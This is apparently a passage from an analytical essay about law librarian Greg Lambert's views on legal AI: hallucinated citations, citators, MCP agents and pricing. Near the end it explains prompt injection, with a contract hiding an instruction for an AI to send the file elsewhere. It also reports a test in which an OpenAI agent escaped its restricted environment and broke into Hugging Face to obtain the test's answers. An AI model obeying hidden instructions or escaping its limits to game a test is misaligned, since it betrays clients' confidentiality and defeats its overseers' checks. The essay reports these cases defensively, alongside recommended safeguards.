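An experiment with 127 law students more closely reflected how people use these products. According to LLRX, students using Vincent AI, a RAG tool, made about as many hallucination errors as students using no AI. Those using o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both AI groups worked much faster. The result supports Lambert's view that RAG was a useful first step, at least when a person reviews the output.

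Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton later tested the free chatbots that many people without lawyers use. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell sharply from GPT-3.5 to the early GPT-4o models but then rose again, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. These results suggest that accuracy did not improve steadily up to late 2025, but they don't cover the newer models OpenAI has released since.

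Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI checks citations, using 1,300 excerpts from briefs, many with planted errors. With access to legal databases and the web, GPT-5 caught every non-existent case and 84% of the misrepresented ones. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Two decades earlier, Lambert had helped to put online Oklahoma's numbered paragraphs, which can be cited in place of page numbers.

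### The forecast and the court cases

Charlotin also keeps the most widely cited count of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. He began it in April 2025, and in late May Willison (2025) found 116 cases from 12 countries in it. The total had reached 712 by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest figure is 2,334 as of 23 November 2026, from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

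The quarterly numbers have started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The last figure covers less than two months, and at that pace the full quarter would come to about 200. Some of the drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. He had counted 712 when 2025 ended, but subtracting the 2026 figures from the total now leaves 944 for earlier years. He credits the decline mainly to better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall.

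Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who were not Lambert's subject, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 40% of the 1,058 American cases counted by early June to attorneys. The count includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and it does not give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Use has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use has grown, a falling count implies that the error rate is falling faster than the count.

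In 2023, Curran and colleagues worried that small AI errors would pass from briefs into judgments and gradually alter the common law. That has not happened so far, but it nearly began with *Mata* itself, when the judge attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling and both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days. UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited the fake case by June 2026, in a decision disciplining a lawyer. This is reassuring about invented cases, which are easy to look up, but less so about the subtle misstatements that Curran and colleagues feared most.

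Lambert was wrong about "very temporary". The known cases kept multiplying for more than two years after he wrote, and *Mata* did not deter lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026 as a sign that the problem is "far from solved". Lambert's weaker prediction in the same article, that some advance would "eventually" reduce hallucination to a risk the profession could accept, is holding up better. Lawyers have adopted the tools in large numbers, and he was right that they would not get years to think about it first. Whether the risk is now acceptable depends on how often the current Westlaw and Lexis tools make errors, and neither the Vals nor the Princeton test covered them.

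## Chief innovation officer and the arrival of AI agents, from August 2025

On 19 August 2025, Jackson Walker named Lambert its first chief innovation officer. The firm created the post to speed up its adoption of new technology, including generative AI and automation (Jackson Walker, 2025). Lambert was to work with practice groups and administrative departments to find uses for the technology, manage pilot programmes, and oversee the rollout of new tools across the firm, which had more than 500 lawyers.

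The firm made Bill Finner chief information officer at the same time. Finner, who had run its networks, kept charge of the data centres, cloud systems and cybersecurity, and his job included negotiating technology contracts. The split resembles the one Lambert and Scott Preston sketched in 2010 between maintaining systems and using them. It also went against the pattern Lambert had complained about in Denver that year, because the firm gave the new work to its librarian.

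Lambert told Legal IT Insider that he wanted to turn AI from pilots and one-off projects into tools that made lawyers' work faster (*Jackson Walker promotes Bill Finner to CIO and Greg Lambert to CINO*). He expected law firms to struggle over the next year to move from experiments to "secure, scalable adoption". He said experimenting had already had a big impact at Jackson Walker, but gave no example.

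Little is on record about the firm's AI projects. In July 2026, in The Geek in Review's *From AI Personas to Rogue Agents*, Lambert said "We have Harvey", an AI assistant for lawyers that runs on the big AI companies' models. He did not say how many of the firm's lawyers use it, or for what. He also has Microsoft's Copilot, which he uses to find old emails, and subscribes to Claude ($200), Gemini and ChatGPT ($20 each). He was hiring for innovation roles and getting applicants from outside the legal industry, which reminded him of the early 2000s, when knowledge-management staff from the collapsed accounting firm Arthur Andersen moved into law firms.

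Since January 2026 he has also published *Beyond the Model*, a series of stories about how AI changes a fictional law firm. One partner at Jackson Walker liked the stories that explained how retrieval works but not the ones about business models. The partner told Lambert that he already knew how he was running the business.

### The plug-ins and the share-price fall

In early February 2026, investors sold shares in the big legal publishers after Anthropic released legal plug-ins for its agent product, Claude Cowork. Lambert, without citing a source, put the two-day falls at about 18% for Thomson Reuters, 14% for LexisNexis's parent company RELX, and 13% for Wolters Kluwer. People on social media called the sell-off the "Claude Crash". In *After the Claude Crash* (2026), an article for The Texas Lawbook, Lambert argued that investors had misunderstood what these companies sell.

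An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers a prompt. If a client receives a non-disclosure agreement, for example, a chatbot can summarise the text once a lawyer pastes it in, but an agent can fetch the agreement, compare each clause with the firm's playbook (its written list of acceptable terms), flag the departures and draft new wording for a lawyer to review. The plug-ins equip Claude for specific legal tasks like this.

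The agent also needs access to the firm's files. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which ABA Journal describes as an open standard, provides it. A firm puts a program called an MCP server in front of a system such as its document store. The server sends the agent a list of available operations, such as searching or opening a file, and the inputs each one needs. The agent chooses an operation, and the server runs it and returns the text, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

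Lambert compared MCP to USB-C, the standard plug for phones and laptops. Connecting ten AI tools to twenty databases could take two hundred separate links without a shared standard, but with MCP each of the thirty products needs only its own MCP connection.

According to Lambert, investors reasoned that a general agent would make specialised legal software replaceable. He agreed about much of that software. Lawyers can now "vibe-code" a simple tool by describing it to an AI in plain English, so they have less reason to pay for a rigid app that does most of the same job. But he thought investors were wrong to treat Thomson Reuters and RELX as software companies, because their lasting asset was edited legal content. He also said that law firms buy slowly, after reviews of privacy, confidentiality and ethics. Two days of share trading don't show whether any firm cancelled a subscription.

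### Cheap drafts and expensive checking

Lambert argued that as drafting gets cheaper, agents produce more text, and checking becomes the bottleneck because lawyers remain responsible for all of it. He concluded that citators and edited secondary sources would become more valuable because lawyers and their agents need them for checking. He also expected plain interface software to lose most of its value because an agent could reproduce it in a weekend.

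He thought the edited material would be hard to copy because it depends on so much human judgement. UConn Law Library's *Meet the new Westlaw, same as the old Westlaw?* describes how West's attorney-editors read each case, summarise its points of law in headnotes and file each headnote under a numbered topic. People at Shepard's also decide whether a later court followed, criticised or overruled a case. Lambert's Texas examples included *O'Connor's Texas Rules*, a practical guide to civil trials and their deadlines, and *Vernon's Texas Codes Annotated*, which links each statute to the decisions that have applied it.

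When Lambert predicted in 2016 that legal information would become a commodity, he credited librarians with adding the value. The 2026 article gives much more of that credit to the publishers' editors.

There is some anecdotal evidence of the bottleneck. In The Geek in Review's *Legal AI, Trust, and Agents* (2026), Lambert said many lawyers were telling him that AI gave them an answer quickly but that they spent almost as much time verifying it. He didn't say exactly what they were comparing that time with. He had been more positive about the tools in the podcast's last episode of 2025 (The Geek in Review, 2025). He said legal research results, though not perfect, had improved over the previous six months as vendors combined AI search with data on how courts rank and how later cases treat earlier ones.

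Even if checking became the bottleneck, a good, cheap substitute would hold down the prices of KeyCite and Shepard's. Lambert answered that challengers, whom he did not name, publicly concede their automated citators still trail the established ones, and that being right nine times in ten is not good enough for legal work. Elsewhere in the article he asked what it would cost if a firm's "associate bot" made a thousand KeyCite calls a day. At that volume, a citator with 90% accuracy would get about a hundred checks wrong every day, and one with 99% accuracy would still get about ten wrong.

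But overall accuracy can mislead here. Suppose 50 of the thousand cases are no longer good law. A citator that marked every case as good would be 95% accurate but would catch none of the 50. A lawyer needs to know how many of the 50 a citator catches and how many good cases it wrongly flags, and Lambert gave neither figure for any product. He also gave no error rate for KeyCite or Shepard's, though he admitted that no citator is infallible.

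Several companies are trying to catch up. According to 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, Descrybe's founders described a citator, trained on 30 million citations, that examines how later courts treated each issue in a case. Descrybe's paid tools cost $10 a month, or $20 for commercial use. John Rizner of Filevine, which makes legal software, said on Lambert's podcast that traditional citators often give different results for the same case. Filevine's system also looks for decisions on the same doctrine that never cite one another, then has several models assess possible conflicts. Both companies are describing their own products, but if Rizner is right that the established citators often disagree, they are a less reliable standard than Lambert's article implies.

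General models can also do part of the checking. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 did well at spotting invented and misrepresented cases. But the test did not directly measure whether a model can tell that a real, accurately described case has lost its authority. That is the citator's main job, and it is the kind of check on which Lambert's claim is strongest. He also doubted on legal grounds that AI companies could absorb the editors' work. He thought the litigation between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence, over the use of editorial content to train AI, had reinforced that publishers' additions were not free material for training general models.

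### Which work goes to agents

Lambert would give agents the administrative work first, such as routing new matters, preliminary conflicts checks, calendars and sorting documents. They could also write first drafts and review contracts against a playbook. He wanted substantive research to stay based on Westlaw, Lexis and the Texas treatises, which agents would use through MCP. An associate would then check the draft, adapt it to the judge's preferences and explain the risks to the client.

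He therefore wanted firms to teach verification and judgement first and "mechanical research second". This order may not work, because junior lawyers have traditionally learned to recognise a doubtful case by reading a lot of cases, and he did not explain what would replace that practice.

Lambert's safeguards follow from the access that agents need. He recommends that a firm keep a list of approved connectors and review the security of each. It should limit an agent to named collections of documents, since, as he put it, "'All drives' is not a scope". It should also log the prompts, the tools the agent used, the sources it cited and what it produced. A person should approve court filings, advice and anything else sent out under a lawyer's name. Jackson Walker's summary, *Greg Lambert Featured in The Texas Lawbook* (2026), condenses this to a rule that nothing ships without a review gate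 and an audit trail. The summary reports his advice to lawyers generally, not the firm's own practice.

He also told firms to test for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A contract from the other side might contain a hidden instruction for any AI system to send the whole file elsewhere. The agent receives both its owner's instructions and the contract as text, so it may follow the hidden instruction instead. Restricting what the agent can access limits the damage if this happens.

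Approving a connector once may not be enough. In a conversation about AI governance on The Geek in Review, Lambert complained that vendors add capabilities every week and sometimes move a firm from a closed set of sources to the open internet with little warning. In July 2026 he discussed a test in which an OpenAI agent got out of its restricted environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find the test's answers. He called the incident a turning point and noted that OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails and relied on the environment to contain it. Later in the episode he joked that giving AI rules "works every time". His February list includes incident response, a plan for stopping an agent and undoing its actions, but most of the list depends on access limits holding.

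Lambert cited Texas Ethics Opinion 705 to show that human review was compulsory. He paraphrased it as requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, to understand how their tools work and where the data goes, and to bill honestly. He read it to mean that lawyers must not charge for time they did not spend and should address AI costs in the engagement letter if they plan to pass them on. A duty to verify supports his claim that somebody must check the agent's work. It gives weaker support to the claim about citators, because a lawyer could meet that duty with any reliable method of checking.

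### What has happened to access

Lambert thought Westlaw and Lexis could either keep lawyers inside their own products or let outside agents call their content through MCP and charge for the use. He described this as a shift "from portals to pipes", and expected both strategies to continue. MidPage, a smaller research company, already let Claude search its cases without the lawyer visiting its website.

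On 12 May 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, with 12 plug-ins for different practice areas and 20 MCP connectors. According to *Legal AI* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, the connectors reach Westlaw, Practical Law and CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters's AI assistant), as well as Harvey and the document systems iManage and NetDocuments. LexisNexis also took part, according to trade coverage quoted in *Several items re: Anthropic's recent announcement*.

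LexisNexis was still selective about outside access. Its chief technology officer, Dickason (2026), wrote in *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* that some integrations needed more development before customers could use them for legal work. He was sure that agents mattered, and told Seyfarth's podcast that they had started to do real work in software around November 2025 and spread to law around February.

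Thomson Reuters (2026) made CoCounsel available inside other companies' tools through MCP but refused to become "a passive content layer for someone else's interface". Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, told Lambert and Gebauer that MCP "changes access, not advantage". He said the company supplies judgement and verification as well as documents. One product, nicknamed the "BS Detector" by staff, checks a brief claim by claim and lists the support for each. If it works well, it will relieve the bottleneck Lambert described, and Thomson Reuters will profit from it.

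So far this fits his forecast quite well, because Claude calls Westlaw instead of replacing it. The risk for the publishers is that Anthropic expands further into legal research. Its May release also included a partnership with the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court decisions for free. A model company with free case law and an adequate automated citator would need the publishers much less, at least for routine questions. In April, Legaltech News's *Gen AI Disruption Is Hitting Legal Research. Are Legacy Players Under Threat?* (2026) still left open whether start-ups or the established companies were better placed.

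*Shadow UX and the Upcoming Fight Over Legal Research* (2026), an April post on 3 Geeks and Law Blog, raises a different problem. Lambert may have written it, but the blog has other contributors, so the argument may not be his. In the post's hypothetical example, an associate gets a memo from an AI chat window in 24 minutes and never opens Westlaw, although the agent used it. A red KeyCite flag is hard to miss on Westlaw's own page, but an agent receives the warning as one field in a block of data. If the model leaves it out of the summary, the lawyer never sees it.

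In *After the Claude Crash*, Lambert treats the editors' work as exceptionally well suited to agents, but his argument has a gap, because a citator protects the lawyer only if its warning reaches the lawyer. The blog post proposes that vendors send a case's status as a clearly labelled field with a link to the decision behind it, and that lawyers ask the agent to repeat the KeyCite or Shepard's signal word for word. Lambert raised a related question in June, when he asked Hron whether Thomson Reuters was in effect making two versions of its content, one for people and one for agents.

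### Pricing, billing and the cost of AI

Research companies have mostly charged law firms per seat, a fee for each lawyer with access. Lambert predicted that these fees would not disappear immediately, but that vendors would also propose charging for "pipes", or data connections, per call, per matter or for a pool of use across the firm. He expected negotiations in 2026 and 2027 over whether an agent could store headnotes or reuse passages from a treatise. He also thought vendors would bundle content, AI and verification, so that a firm wanting only the data connection would have to ask for it. He had fought LexisNexis over a similar policy in 2018 as president of the law librarians' association.

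The best evidence for metered pricing comes from outside legal research. Legora, which sells a general AI platform to law firms, switched its Agent Pro product to usage-based pricing. That supports the direction of Lambert's forecast, but it doesn't show what Westlaw or Lexis charges when an agent checks a case. The "Shadow UX" post predicted that those companies would add an agent fee and raise the price of seats that lawyers used less and less.

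Metering also raises the old question of who pays. AI companies charge for tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and an agent working through a long file can use many of them. Gebauer compared this with the early days of Lexis and Westlaw, when firms passed research charges on to clients until the clients objected. Lambert replied, apparently joking, that firms would just track the cost and pass it on. He later interviewed Paul Lee of the patent-software company Patlytics, who, according to Lambert's episode notes, warned firms against spending $50,000 on AI for a $5,000 matter.

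Lambert wrote in February that an agent would do ten hours of research and drafting in seconds, an associate would then check the work, and "billing models will follow". If checking takes two hours, a firm that bills honestly by the hour loses eight hours of revenue and may also have to pay for the AI. If checking takes nine hours, the client saves little. He has since raised the conflict between saving time and billing by the hour with several guests, but has not proposed a specific fee to replace hourly billing.

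He was more definite about the cost of tokens, predicting in July 2026 that it would be "a nonstory" in two or three years because models would become more efficient and Chinese and open-source competitors would push prices down. He based this partly on a saying that shortages are always followed by gluts. Cheaper tokens do not guarantee a smaller bill, however. If the price falls by 90% but a firm's agents use twenty times as many tokens, the firm pays twice as much.

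Lambert also predicted that people would be talking in 2027 about "harnesses", the software around a model that sets its rules, steps and output format. He was enthusiastic about a demonstration in which a harness produced the same kind of result whichever model it used. That consistency may be all a firm needs for a task like sorting invoices. In legal research, a harness can make an agent run KeyCite on every case and put the result in the same place each time, but the model can still misread the case.
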